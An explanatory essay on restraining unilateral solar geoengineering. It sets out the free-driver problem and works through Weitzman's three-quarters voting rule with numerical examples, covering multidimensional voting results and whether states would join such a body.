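# Voting rules, compensation and small-group agreements to restrain unilateral solar geoengineering

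## Why the state that wants the most cooling decides, and what a remedy must do

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is a proposed method of cooling the Earth by putting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect a small part of incoming sunlight back to space. It is the best-understood form of solar geoengineering, which United Nations and European documents call solar radiation modification (SRM). Nobody has deployed SAI at a scale that affects the climate, but it is already a problem for international politics because it may be cheap enough for one state to set the temperature for all the others. Economists and lawyers have proposed restraining such a state through a supermajority vote on deployment, payments to the state that wants to deploy, liability and compensation funds, insurance that pays out on weather readings, and agreements among a few states. Whether any of these could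 work depends on what SAI does and who could do it.

### What SAI would do to the climate

Part of the evidence that SAI would cool the planet comes from volcanoes. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw 17 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the atmosphere. The gas formed sulfuric acid particles that lowered the average global temperature by up to 0.5°C for about a year and a half, according to *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (2026), Erbach's briefing for the European Parliament. An SAI programme would imitate the eruption with high-flying aircraft. In the models that Erbach reviewed, 1°C of cooling would take roughly as much sulfur dioxide each year as Pinatubo released. The particles stay up for only one to three years, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them, perhaps for a century. If the flights stopped abruptly,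 the suppressed warming would return within one or two decades, which scientists call termination shock. SAI would also leave the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and the oceans would go on acidifying.

Winds spread the particles around the globe, so no state could cool only itself, but the effects would differ from region to region. Greenhouse gases trap heat day and night at every latitude, while the particles weaken sunlight, which is strongest at midday and in the tropics. The cooling would therefore not match the warming in every place, and rainfall would not return to its old pattern even where temperature did. *Solar Radiation Modification*, a 2025 issues note from the United Nations Environment Programme, lists weaker monsoons in South and East Asia among the side effects that models suggest, along with changes in the snow and glaciers that feed rivers. The effects also depend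 heavily on where aircraft release the particles. Cooling one hemisphere more than the other shifts the tropical rain belt, and the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* briefing warns that uncoordinated use by one party in a single hemisphere could have large effects on regions far away.

States would also choose different amounts of cooling, even if they agreed on all the science. A hot country whose harvests fail in heatwaves has more to gain from a degree of cooling than a cold country that expects a longer growing season. A country that depends on the monsoon might want relief from the heat but fear the change in rainfall.

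### Free driving

A state's ideal level is the amount of cooling it would choose for itself. Cost estimates suggest that a state with a high ideal level would not need partners to help pay for SAI, and so would not have to give them a say in how much to do. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, put the average cost of a programme that starts small and grows at about $2.25 billion a year. A full degree of cooling would cost tens of billions of dollars a year, according to both Erbach and Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* On the defence figures that Horton and colleagues cite, $30 billion would be about 3 per cent of what the United States spent on its military in 2023, and more than a quarter of what Russia spent. The programme is therefore not cheap for every state, but it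 is cheap compared with the alternatives. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a paper on how geoengineering would affect asset prices, puts the cost of addressing climate change at around $1 trillion a year and the harm from climate change at around $10 trillion.

These are the direct costs of aircraft, fuel and sulfur. They leave out what a failed monsoon would cost farmers in another country, and the deploying state has no need to count those losses unless some rule makes it pay for them.

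Suppose that three states are able to deploy, and that their ideal levels are zero, half a degree and one degree of cooling. The second state puts up enough particles for half a degree. The third still finds the world too warm and adds another half, so the world gets one degree of cooling. The second can then ground its own aircraft to save money, because the third will make up the difference. The first state can only object, because adding cooling is cheap, whereas removing it would take some form of counter-geoengineering, such as releasing gases that warm the planet, which would have its own side effects and opponents. The free driver is the state that wants the most cooling and can impose its preferred level on all others at little cost to itself. The level reached when no rule binds anyone is the free-driver outcome. *The Geoengineering Put* credits the name to a 2015 paper by the economist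 Martin Weitzman, whose formal model leads to a supermajority rule, under which a change needs more than a bare majority of the votes.

The third state wants one degree of cooling, but there is no reason to expect that this is best for the three states together. The social optimum is the level of cooling that minimizes the parties' total losses, where a party's loss is the harm it suffers from getting more or less cooling than its ideal level. In the example, the social optimum lies between zero and one degree, depending on how much each state is harmed when cooling differs from its ideal. If the third state suffers severely from heat and the first would barely notice a little cooling, a ban on SAI, which would hold cooling at zero, could leave the group further from the optimum than the free driver would.

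Emission cuts have the opposite problem. They are expensive for the state that makes them but benefit everyone, so each state is tempted to free ride by leaving the cuts to others, and the world cuts too little. A climate treaty therefore has to push its members to do something expensive, whereas a treaty on SAI has to restrain at least one state that would gladly pay for the whole programme.

### Who could be the free driver

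Wanting the most cooling is not enough. The aircraft that SAI needs do not exist yet, and Smith (2024) advised anyone drawing up scenarios to assume about two decades between a funded decision to launch and the target level of cooling. Horton and colleagues examined a fast and large programme, 1°C of cooling by the middle of the century, which they themselves do not regard as sensible. It would take a fleet of somewhere between just under a hundred and several hundred specialised aircraft, flying from bases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. They counted ten states with the aerospace industry to build it: the United States, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. The free driver would therefore be the most eager member of a short list. A small island state that is losing its land to the sea is not on it. (Wake Smith, a researcher at Yale, is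 an author of all three of the studies of cost and logistics used so far, so they are not independent checks on one another.)

Some scholars think a state is unlikely to deploy alone, because other states could punish it. Horton and colleagues argue that only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition. China could deter India, for example, by cutting off the ingredients its drug industry depends on. Even if this is right, the remedies matter, because nobody can predict how a dispute between the two strongest powers would end. *The Geoengineering Put* also points out that the threat of lone deployment may be enough to lead other states to deploy jointly with the state that wants it. Those partners would still have to settle how much cooling to produce and who pays for the damage. Deterrence also depends on the United States and China caring enough to punish other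 states. Horton and colleagues assume they would, and accept that other states would have more freedom to deploy if they did not.

### Three tests for a remedy

No world government can impose a scheme on states that dislike it, so a remedy has to give them a reason to accept it. Economists call a scheme incentive-compatible when the parties gain by following its rules. In mechanism design, which studies how to write rules for people with private wishes, the term often covers only honest reporting of those wishes. A wider sense is more useful for a treaty among sovereign states, in which parties must gain by reporting their wishes honestly, by joining, and by complying once they have joined.

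Honest reporting matters because only the state knows its ideal level of cooling, and it may have reasons to misstate that level. If a treaty set the cooling at the average of the levels members declared, a state that wanted half a degree could declare two degrees to raise the average.

The free driver is the state least likely to join. It can have its ideal level by acting alone, so it loses by entering a body that would vote for less, unless the body offers it something in return. Other states may stay out for different reasons. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, paid for three crisis simulations, which are described in its *Who decides?* (2026). A total of 35 academics, policy experts and people from civil society played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and red lines, in simulations that lasted two days each.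 None of the three groups agreed on a framework for governing SAI. Strategic competition and sovereignty influenced the talks more than the climate did, and the players who represented states exploited the blurred line between research and deployment to protect experiments at home. The simulations are weak evidence of how ministers would act, because the players were not ministers, but real negotiations have not gone much better.

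A remedy must also secure compliance, because a state might take a payment for holding back and then send up its aircraft anyway. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each member prefers to keep, even though no outside authority can compel it to. Nearly all agreements between great powers are of this kind.

Compliance also requires that other parties can detect breaches, because an offender faces no consequences for a breach that nobody notices. Detection looks likely for large deployments. *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs* (Smith, Alberola and colleagues, 2026) works out how much material a programme would need before it had discernible effects in other states, and compares that with what civilian observers could see. Satellites that already monitor sulfur from point sources could detect the plumes soon after injection, and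 observers could spot the aircraft, both long before the climate changed. The number of flights alone would make secrecy hard. Smith and Wagner estimated about 4,000 flights in the first year, rising by about 4,000 a year to some 60,000 in the fifteenth.

Smith, Alberola and colleagues accept, however, that a state could easily hide small experiments, so a treaty that caps large deployments would be easier to police than one that forbids every outdoor test. It is also much easier to show that a state injected sulfur than to show that the sulfur caused a drought. Erbach notes that natural variability masks the effects of SAI, and once a programme was running, nobody could observe the climate that would have existed without it. This is a central problem for a rule that makes a state pay for harm, but a minor one for a rule that limits how much it may inject.

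### International governance at the end of 2026

No international body has the authority to approve or stop a deployment. Erbach found no treaty specifically on solar geoengineering and no agreement even on which organisation should draft one. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted what amounts to a moratorium in 2010 and reaffirmed it in 2024, but its text only invites states to hold back until there is adequate scientific justification. A 1970s convention prohibits modifying the environment for military or hostile purposes, but a state that wanted to cool itself would say the convention did not apply. At the UN Environment Assembly, attempts at a resolution failed in 2019 and in 2024, when states could not agree even to set up the expert group Switzerland had proposed. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, object to the common description of the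 field as ungoverned, and list codes of conduct, ethical principles and expert assessments going back to 2009. These can influence what researchers do, but they would not hold back a government that had decided to deploy.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published a working paper on SRM in May 2026, and de Richter (2026) reproduced its summary of findings on a geoengineering mailing list. The summary says that current knowledge "does not support SRM as a viable climate response", that the methods are not ready for deployment, and that the models behind them rely heavily on idealised assumptions. It accepts research as a limited inquiry under globally coordinated oversight, and asks for a full assessment of risks and feasibility. Several of the experts quoted in SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts* complained that the paper's subtitle, which echoes the finding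 on viability, was harsher than its contents. Kwesi Quagraine, a Ghanaian climate scientist whose work the paper cites, pointed out that having too little evidence to justify deployment does not show that the method cannot work. Campaigners for a non-use agreement, a commitment by states not to develop, test outdoors or deploy solar geoengineering, object that UNEP should not have favoured more research. UNEP's 2025 issues note counts a rise in research funding from roughly $35 million in 2010–2014 to over $110 million in 2020–2024. ARIA is now spending £56.8 million on climate cooling, and Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-US company developing its own particles and delivery system, raised $60 million in October 2025.

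The UN climate talks are unlikely to settle the matter soon. COP31, the annual conference, closed in Antalya on 22 November 2026 without its main decision, after the European Union, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a draft that did not mention fossil fuels, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). The dispute was not about solar geoengineering, and delegates did adopt several narrower decisions. But the talks run on consensus, so any party can block a text, and blocking one does not stop a state that can act without it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that the parties also failed to agree on the agenda item about how they make decisions and postponed it to the next session.

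## Weitzman's three-quarters voting rule

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, proposed using a vote to restrain the free driver. He released the idea as a working paper, *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2012), and published a revised version under the same title in 2015. Under his rule, increasing the amount of cooling requires three quarters of the votes, while reducing it requires only a quarter. He proved that in a simple model this rule leads to the social optimum.

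### The model

The world has n nations. Nation i has m_i citizens, who all want the same thing, and its ideal level of cooling is x_i. The actual level of cooling is y, and nobody can escape it. If y is higher than x_i, each citizen of nation i gets more cooling than they want and suffers a loss of

λ(y − x_i).

If y is lower than x_i, each citizen gets too little and suffers a loss of

(1 − λ)(x_i − y).

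The number λ (lambda), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how harmful too much cooling is compared with too little. At λ = 1/2 the two are equally harmful. At λ = 3/4, a degree too much does three times as much harm as a degree too little, because the two errors are weighted 3/4 and 1/4.

Weitzman compares the choice to a criminal trial, where most people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. He assumes λ is above 1/2 for solar geoengineering because, in his judgement, the dangers of overdoing it are probably greater than those of doing too little. In the working paper, he called the dangers of overdoing it potentially "much more" serious. In the published article, he dropped the "much" and added that the logic could be reversed in some scenarios. One such scenario might be a world already losing an ice sheet.

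In this notation the free-driver outcome is the highest x_i, which leaves every other nation with more cooling than it wants.

To find the social optimum, Weitzman adds up the losses of all citizens:

L(y) = λ × (the sum of m_i(y − x_i) over nations that get too much) + (1 − λ) × (the sum of m_i(x_i − y) over nations that get too little).

The optimum, y*, is the level at which L(y) is smallest.

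### Why the vote arrives at the optimum

Let F(y) be the share of the world's people whose ideal level is y or lower, and let F−(y) be the share whose ideal level is lower than y. The two differ only if some nation's ideal level is exactly y.

Suppose that the cooling stands at y and somebody raises it very slightly. People in the share F(y) already have as much as they want or more, so each of them loses λ per unit of extra cooling. The rest, a share of 1 − F(y), move closer to their ideal, and each gains 1 − λ per unit. The average loss therefore changes at the rate

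λF(y) − (1 − λ)(1 − F(y)) = F(y) − (1 − λ).

A slight increase is worthwhile whenever this is negative, which means whenever F(y) is smaller than 1 − λ. The same reckoning for a slight decrease shows that it is worthwhile whenever F−(y) is larger than 1 − λ. At the optimum neither move helps, so

F−(y*) ≤ 1 − λ ≤ F(y*).

Checking small changes in y is enough to find the optimum, y*. F(y) never falls as y rises, so once a further increase stops being worthwhile, no later increase can be worthwhile. For λ = 3/4, if the world's people are ranked from those who want the least cooling to those who want the most, y* is the ideal level of the person a quarter of the way up the ranking.

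Each person has one vote. An increase passes if it gets at least a share λ of the votes, and a decrease passes if it gets at least 1 − λ. If the current level is y* and someone proposes a higher one, everyone whose ideal is y* or lower votes against it, because it would take them further from their ideal. That leaves at most 1 − F(y*) in favour, which by the condition above is no more than λ. If someone proposes a lower level, only people whose ideals lie below y* might support it, and their share, F−(y*), is no more than 1 − λ. Both proposals therefore fail unless support exactly equals the required share.

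Conversely, at any level other than the optimum, one of the two small moves must be worthwhile. If F(y) is smaller than 1 − λ, then more than λ of the people want more cooling than y, and they have enough votes to pass a slight increase. If F−(y) is larger than 1 − λ, the people who want less have enough votes to pass a slight decrease. So the optimum is the only level that survives every vote.

The rule can produce ties. With four equal blocs that want 0, 1, 2 and 3, and λ = 3/4, exactly three quarters would vote to go from 0 to 1, and exactly a quarter could vote to go back. The total loss is the same at both levels, so the outcome does not matter to the group as a whole, but a real assembly would need a tie-breaking rule.

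A vote can do this because each person's loss changes at one of only two rates, λ or 1 − λ. Counting the people on each side is therefore enough to tell whether a little more cooling is worthwhile. When λ = 1/2, the theorem becomes the median voter theorem, in which a simple majority chooses the middle voter's ideal.

### Five blocs

Suppose the world consists of five blocs, each with one unit of population, whose ideal levels are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 (in tenths of a degree, for example). With λ = 3/4, the losses are as follows.

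| Level of cooling | Losses of blocs that get too much | Losses of blocs that get too little | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 6.75 | 1 | 7.75 |
| 8 | 18.75 | 0 | 18.75 |

The optimum is 1, where the first bloc has one unit too many and loses 0.75. The last three blocs are short by 1, 3 and 7 units and lose 0.25 per unit, or 2.75 in all. The total loss is therefore 3.5, and the free-driver level of 8 would cause more than five times as much. A simple majority would choose the median level, 2, which is slightly worse than the optimum, because majority voting gives equal weight to too much cooling and too little.

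Three of the five blocs, or 60 per cent, would vote to raise cooling from 1 to 2, but the rule requires 75 per cent, so the proposal fails. Only the first bloc would vote to lower it from 1 to 0. That proposal also fails, because the bloc has 20 per cent of the votes and a decrease needs 25 per cent. Four blocs would have voted to raise cooling to 1 if it had started at 0, and four would have voted to lower it to 1 if the free driver had already taken it to 8.

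A complete ban, which holds cooling at 0, costs only 3.75 in this example, so the vote is barely an improvement on it, but that result depends on the numbers. If one bloc wanted 0 and the other four wanted 8, a ban would cost 8 and the free-driver level only 6. Cooling would then be set at 8, with 80 per cent voting in favour. Weitzman allows for this case in a note to the 2015 article. His rule is therefore not a bar to SAI as such, and it would sometimes permit all the cooling the free driver wanted.

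The low threshold for decreases is essential. Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that a range of levels becomes impossible to change if changes in both directions need the same supermajority. If the five blocs needed 75 per cent to go down as well as up, four of them would have to agree on any change, and no level from 1 to 4 could be changed. A programme that began at 4 would stay there, with more than twice the loss of the optimum. Under Weitzman's rule, the final level does not depend on the starting point. He admits that "supermajority" is a loose name for the rule, since only increases need one.

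### Three quarters, and an assembly to apply it

The theorem holds for any λ, so it doesn't determine which λ to use. Weitzman chose 3/4 "somewhat arbitrarily" to have a definite number to discuss. He suggests that someone more cautious might prefer 4/5 and someone less cautious 2/3. For the five blocs, the choice among these hardly matters. The optimum is 1 for every λ between 0.6 and 0.8, although at exactly 0.8 a level of 0 would be equally good. A disagreement about whether too much or too little cooling is worse would matter. If too little were three times as bad as too much, λ would be 1/4 and the optimum would rise to 4.

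States that know their ideal levels would not argue about λ in good faith. A hot country would find reasons for a low threshold and a cold one for a high threshold. Weitzman therefore proposes that a constitutional convention fix the number well before anyone is ready to deploy, while states are still behind a "veil of ignorance" about how they will fare under the rule. But governments already know a good deal about who suffers most from heat, so they can predict how they would fare better than they could have when climate change was a distant prospect.

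The institution he sketches has three parts. A general assembly votes on the level of cooling, with each country's votes in proportion to its population. An executive carries out the decisions and penalizes states that disobey. A judicial arm settles disputes. The assembly would keep voting as opinions changed, so countries could raise or lower the level without renegotiating the treaty.

If votes were weighted by population, India and China, each with between 17 and 18 per cent of the world's people, could together block any increase and force any decrease. Neither could block an increase alone. The United States, with about 4 per cent, would need many allies to do either. Weitzman does not insist on population weights, and his proof works for any weights the members have accepted beforehand.

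Weitzman sees one advantage of his voting rule over treaties that limit emissions. Cutting emissions is expensive, so governments argue over who pays before they can settle how much to cut. Members of his assembly could vote on the level of geoengineering straight away, without transfers between them. He still calls the proposal naive. There are few precedents for international votes that bind the losers, and he says he has no good answer to why a state would agree to take part.

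### Why honest voting pays

If states did take part, the three-quarters rule would give them no reason to lie about how much cooling they want. Averaging the declared levels instead would reward lying. The levels the five blocs actually want average 3, but the bloc that wants 8 could raise the average to 8 by declaring 33 if the others declared honestly.

Under Weitzman's rule the outcome is the second-lowest of the five ideal levels. Suppose the assembly skips the debates, asks each bloc for its ideal level, and adopts the second-lowest answer, which is 1. The bloc that wants 8 gains nothing by declaring a higher level, because the second-lowest answer is still 1. It can change the result only by declaring less than 1, which would lower the cooling and leave it worse off. The bloc that wants 0 can change the result only by declaring more than 1, which would raise the cooling and also leave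 it worse off. The bloc that wants 1 already gets its ideal, so it has no reason to declare anything else.

Rules of this kind are called positional dictators because the voter at a fixed position in the ordering decides the outcome. Under Weitzman's rule, that voter is a quarter of the way along the line. He cites a textbook by the economist Hervé Moulin for the fact that groups cannot manipulate such rules either, meaning that no set of voters can all gain by misreporting together. This assumes that voters do not pay one another. If the three most eager blocs bought the vote of the bloc that wants 1, they would have 80 per cent of the vote, which is enough to move up to 2.

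Weitzman's rule is a case of a general result in Moulin (1980), *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*. Moulin considered voters who each report only their favourite point on a line, and asked which rules are efficient, treat all voters alike and never reward a voter for lying. Every such rule adds some fixed ballots to the real ones and takes the median of them all. Later authors call the fixed ballots phantom voters, and Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, link Moulin's description of these rules to several others. In effect, the three-quarters rule is an ordinary median vote with two phantom ballots for zero cooling added to the five real ones. The seven ballots are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and their median is 1.

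States have reason to vote honestly whatever the exact form of the loss, as long as their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that a state likes a level less the further it is from the state's ideal in either direction. Most states' views of SAI probably have this form, but there could be exceptions. A government might like no programme best but still prefer a large programme to a small one, because the small one would bring all of the diplomatic trouble and little of the relief from heat.

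The result also holds most clearly when states submit their ideal levels once and a formula determines the outcome. In an assembly that debates one proposal after another, somebody has to decide which proposals come up, and delay is harmful. Cardona and Ponsatí (2008) modelled impatient negotiators who bargain over a point on a line, with proposers drawn at random and a required majority anywhere from half to unanimity. The majority that works best in their model depends on how the ideal points are spread. If they are spread symmetrically, everyone prefers unanimity. A threshold that is right for Weitzman's direct comparison of levels may therefore be wrong for an assembly that has to reach a level by bargaining. Collecting the ideal levels and applying the formula would avoid this problem.

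### Unequal stakes and different losses

Honest votes lead to the best outcome only if everyone's losses have the form Weitzman assumed. He acknowledges that he cannot provide a strong foundation for that assumption.

Weitzman's most doubtful assumption is that everyone has equal stakes. In the model, a unit of missing cooling hurts a Bangladeshi farmer as much as a Norwegian office worker. If the bloc that wants 8 instead suffers ten times as much per unit as the others, the optimum becomes 4, with a total loss of 16.75. The vote still settles on 1, because nobody's ideal or share of the votes has changed, and the total loss there is 19.25. With stakes this unequal, the rule does worse than having no rule, since the free-driver outcome would give a total loss of 18.75.

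Voting rules that weight every vote equally share this weakness. Kwiek (2012), in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, studied committees that choose between two options and vote again, at a cost, until one side reaches the required majority. He found that simple majority is inefficient because it does not reflect how strongly people feel. Requiring a supermajority shifts power from the median voter towards more extreme ones. Weitzman's rule shifts power only towards people who want little cooling, whether or not they have the most to lose.

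Weighting votes by stakes would make the theorem's result hold again. If the bloc that wants 8 had ten votes and the other four had one each, the blocs that want 0, 1 and 2 would hold 21 per cent of the votes, which is less than a quarter. Adding the bloc that wants 4 would bring the share to 29 per cent, so the vote would settle on 4, the new optimum. But somebody would have to measure the stakes, and every state would have a reason to exaggerate its own. Population weights are crude, but there is a good argument for them because a census is much harder to dispute than a government's account of the harm it suffers.

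States may also differ in which mistake they fear more. A country with deadly heatwaves is likely to fear too little cooling, while one that depends on the monsoon may fear too much. Suppose the blocs that want 4 and 8 consider underdoing three times as bad as overdoing, so their λ is 1/4, while the other three keep a λ of 3/4. The optimum moves to 2, where the total loss is 8.25, compared with 8.5 at level 1, which the three-quarters vote would choose.

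This error is small and easy to correct. The proof still works with the average λ in place of the common one, as long as each citizen's two rates add up to one. The average here is 0.55, so a rule that required 55 per cent for an increase and 45 per cent for a decrease would produce the right answer. But the members would need to know the average, and a state that wanted more cooling could lower the threshold by claiming a greater fear of too little cooling.

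Nonlinear losses are a deeper problem for the rule. Climate economists usually assume that damage grows more than proportionally with temperature change, so that the second degree hurts more than the first. If each bloc's loss grew with the square of its distance from the ideal, and overdoing still counted three times as much, the optimum for the five blocs would be about 1.9 instead of 1. The optimum would then depend on how far each bloc was from its ideal, as well as on how many blocs wanted more or less. If the most eager bloc came to want 16 instead of 8, the optimum would rise further, but the outcome of the vote would stay the same, since that bloc was already voting for every increase. Weitzman needs linear losses because the optimum would then stay the same too.

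Weitzman does not settle which wider class of preferences the rule is best for. He writes that he can only hope the theorem holds roughly outside its assumptions. In the examples above, the rule does fairly well when states disagree about which mistake is worse, but badly when a minority has far more at stake than everyone else.

### Temperature and rainfall together

The model so far covers only how much cooling each state wants. But SAI would also change rainfall, and two states that want the same amount of cooling could still disagree about rainfall.

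This matters because voting on two things at once can produce an endless cycle of changes. Suppose three equal blocs vote on cooling and rainfall, and their ideal points form a triangle on a graph with one axis for each. Each bloc prefers whichever option is nearer to its ideal. From any point inside the triangle, two of the blocs would both gain from a move towards the side that joins their ideals, and they have two thirds of the votes. From the new point, a different pair would agree on a different move, and so on without end. Miller explains that under simple majority rule a stable point almost never exists in two dimensions, because the voters' ideals would have to balance one another in pairs on opposite sides of it. He adds that the chaos is often less severe than theorists once feared. When many voters are spread out without clusters, majorities keep moving the outcome back towards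 the centre.

A higher threshold can stop the circling. Miller sets out a theorem by the economist Joseph Greenberg, which guarantees a stable point in m dimensions if a change needs more than m/(m + 1) of the votes. With two dimensions that fraction is two thirds, so a three-quarters requirement guarantees a stable point. If states also cared about a third dimension, such as the recovery of the ozone layer, the fraction would rise to three quarters, and a requirement of exactly three quarters would no longer be enough for the guarantee.

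The drawback of this stability is that whatever programme was in place first would stay if every change needed three quarters of the votes. The three blocs in the triangle could never move from any point inside it, because no two of them would have enough votes.

Weitzman's rule avoids that kind of paralysis when members vote only on the amount of cooling, because a quarter of the votes is enough to reduce it. If members voted on cooling and rainfall together, this provision would be open to abuse. A quarter of them could propose slightly less cooling combined with a large shift in rainfall, and pass it against the wishes of the other three quarters. Another quarter could then do the same with the opposite shift in rainfall. It is also unclear how to extend the asymmetry to rainfall, since there is no general reason to treat erring toward more rain as more dangerous than erring toward less.

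The assembly could vote on each issue separately. Miller notes that this always produces a stable result, as long as nobody can propose changing both issues at once. Jennings and colleagues show that states would also still vote honestly, but only if their preferences are separable, meaning that a state's favourite level of rainfall does not depend on the temperature. This is implausible for farming, because crops need more water when it is hot. How the assembly divides the issues also affects the result. In Shi's model, members vote by simple majority on one issue at a time, and redefining the issues can leave them better off on average. Voting first on a total and then on differences is often better than voting on the original issues. For SAI, that might mean voting first on the amount of particles released worldwide and then on the balance between the hemispheres.

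Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff found a more encouraging result. Their paper *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991) extended a theorem they had first published in 1988. Under certain conditions, no alternative can win a 64 per cent majority against the mean voter's ideal point, which is the average of all voters' ideal points, however many issues there are. The threshold is 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 per cent, rounded up.

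Their conditions explain why 64 per cent is so much lower than Greenberg's numbers. Crès and Ünver (2005) describe these conditions in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*. The voters' ideal points must fill a bounded region without holes or dents, and their density must be σ-concave. Roughly, this means that voters may thin out towards the edges but may not gather in separate clusters.

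The triangle shows how much difference this makes. In Greenberg's worst case, all the voters are at the three corners, and two thirds of them can always agree on a change. If the voters are instead spread evenly over the triangle, the mean voter's ideal is its centre of gravity. Each voter chooses the nearer option, so the supporters of any rival to that point all lie on one side of a straight line. The line that gives a rival the most support runs through the centre, parallel to one of the sides. It cuts off a smaller triangle with four ninths of the area and leaves five ninths, or 56 per cent, on the other side. No rival can win more than that, so a 64 per cent requirement is more than enough to protect the mean.

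Venice used a supermajority of about this size to elect its doge, the head of state. According to *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* (Coggins and Perali, 1998), the election procedure the city adopted in 1268 included a threshold that agrees with Caplin and Nalebuff's formula.

However, states fit these conditions poorly. In Weitzman's model, all citizens of a nation share one ideal point, so more than a third of the world's votes would be at two points, India's and China's. That distribution is closer to voters crowded at the corners of the triangle than to voters spread evenly over it. The conditions would be more plausible if people voted individually and opinions within each country varied widely, but governments make treaties.

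Even where the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees less than Weitzman's, only that one particular point would survive a vote. Other points may survive as well, so the starting point matters again. The mean voter's ideal also need not be the social optimum in Weitzman's sense. For the five blocs, the total loss is 6 at the mean of 3, compared with a total loss of 3.5 at the optimum. The mean is best only if losses grow with the square of the distance and overshooting is no worse than undershooting. Proposing the mean also requires knowing where it is, and asking the states for their ideals would again tempt them to misreport, for example by declaring 33.

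Crès and Ünver offer another reason for hope. Politicians disagree about dozens of issues, but their positions often line up along one or two underlying divisions, such as left and right. Crès and Ünver started from Greenberg's worst case and linked the issues at random to a few such divisions. As the number of issues grew, the mean voter's position almost always became stable under simple majority rule. If states' views on SAI depended mainly on how hot they already were, a vote on many effects at once would behave much like a vote on cooling alone, which is close to the case Weitzman's rule was designed for. But India, which has the most votes in his assembly, suffers from heat and also depends on the monsoon, so its position does not fit on a single scale based on heat.

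## Whether states would join and obey a voting body

The three-quarters vote has no effect if the free driver refuses to take part. Weitzman asks why a state would give up its freedom to act alone, but answers only by asking what the alternatives are.

### What each bloc gains or loses by joining

In the earlier example, five blocs have ideal cooling levels of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Without a voting rule, the free driver sets cooling at 8, whereas the three-quarters vote would set it at 1.

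| Bloc's ideal level | Loss without a rule | Loss under the vote | Gain from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 5.25 | 0 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.75 | −1.75 |

The other four blocs together gain 17, while the free driver's loss rises from 0 to 1.75. The free driver will therefore refuse to join unless the others punish it for staying out, pay it to join, or get it to commit before it knows it will be the free driver. A side payment between 1.75 and 17 would leave all five better off, if the four could agree on how to split the cost.

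The voting body needs to bind every state that can deploy and wants more cooling than the vote allows, not just the most eager bloc. If only that bloc were bound to a level of 1, the bloc that wants 4 could leave, raise the cooling to 4 by itself and save 0.75. If the bloc that wants 4 were bound too, the bloc that wants 2 could leave and save 0.25.

The calculation also depends on what states expect to happen without a treaty. Suppose they believe that the great powers would deter any lone deployment, so that the alternative to the vote is no cooling. The bloc that wants 8 would then gain 0.25 by joining, as would the blocs that want 1, 2 and 4. The bloc that wants 0 would lose 0.75 and would refuse to join. Governments that disagree about whether anyone would deploy alone will therefore also disagree about who is making the concession.

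Punishing a state that refuses to join is hard to organize. The executive in Weitzman's scheme can penalize only members, so the other four states would have to impose sanctions themselves. They have 17 to gain, and the sanctions need to reduce the free driver's payoff by only 1.75. But sanctions also hurt the state that imposes them, so each of the four would rather leave them to the other three.

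A vote might help states coordinate even if it binds no one. Schneider and Slantchev (2012), in *Abiding by the Vote*, study groups in which neither a member's own vote nor the result is binding, and in which supporters and opponents of an action can both spend resources to get their way. Members of such groups learn from the vote what the others want. If four blocs out of five voted against more cooling, the fifth would learn how many governments might act against it, although voting against a deployment is much easier than punishing one.

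### Agreeing before states know their interests

Suppose a government does not know which of the five blocs it will belong to when SAI becomes possible, and thinks each equally likely. Its expected loss is 0.7 under the vote and 3.75 without it, so it should sign. It should sign even if it thinks it will probably be the free driver. If p is the probability that it will want 8, and the other four positions are equally likely, its expected gain from joining is

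4.25(1 − p) − 1.75p,

which is positive as long as p is below about 71 per cent.

This result depends on equal stakes. In the earlier case where the most eager bloc has ten times as much at stake, the vote does worse than no rule. A government that thought all five positions equally likely would therefore rightly refuse to join.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave a general account of such early agreements in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine a person choosing the rule by which a group of N members will make a long series of decisions. The person expects to win some votes and lose others, but cannot tell which. The choice of K, the number of members who must agree before the group acts, affects two costs.

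The first is the cost of decisions that go against the person. It falls as K rises and reaches zero at unanimity, when the person can block anything harmful. The second is the cost of reaching a decision, which rises with K, and fastest near unanimity. When everyone must agree, each member can hold out for most of the benefit, whereas a group that needs only some of its members can turn to someone else if one makes exorbitant demands. The best rule is the K that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

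On this reasoning, 51 per cent has no special status, and the best K varies by subject. Where the group could take away members' property, each member risks a large loss unless almost everyone must agree, so members will want a rule close to unanimity. A state that fears for its monsoon might see SAI in the same way. Weitzman also reaches a high threshold, but he derives it from the greater harm of too much cooling, and his model leaves out the time and effort of bargaining.

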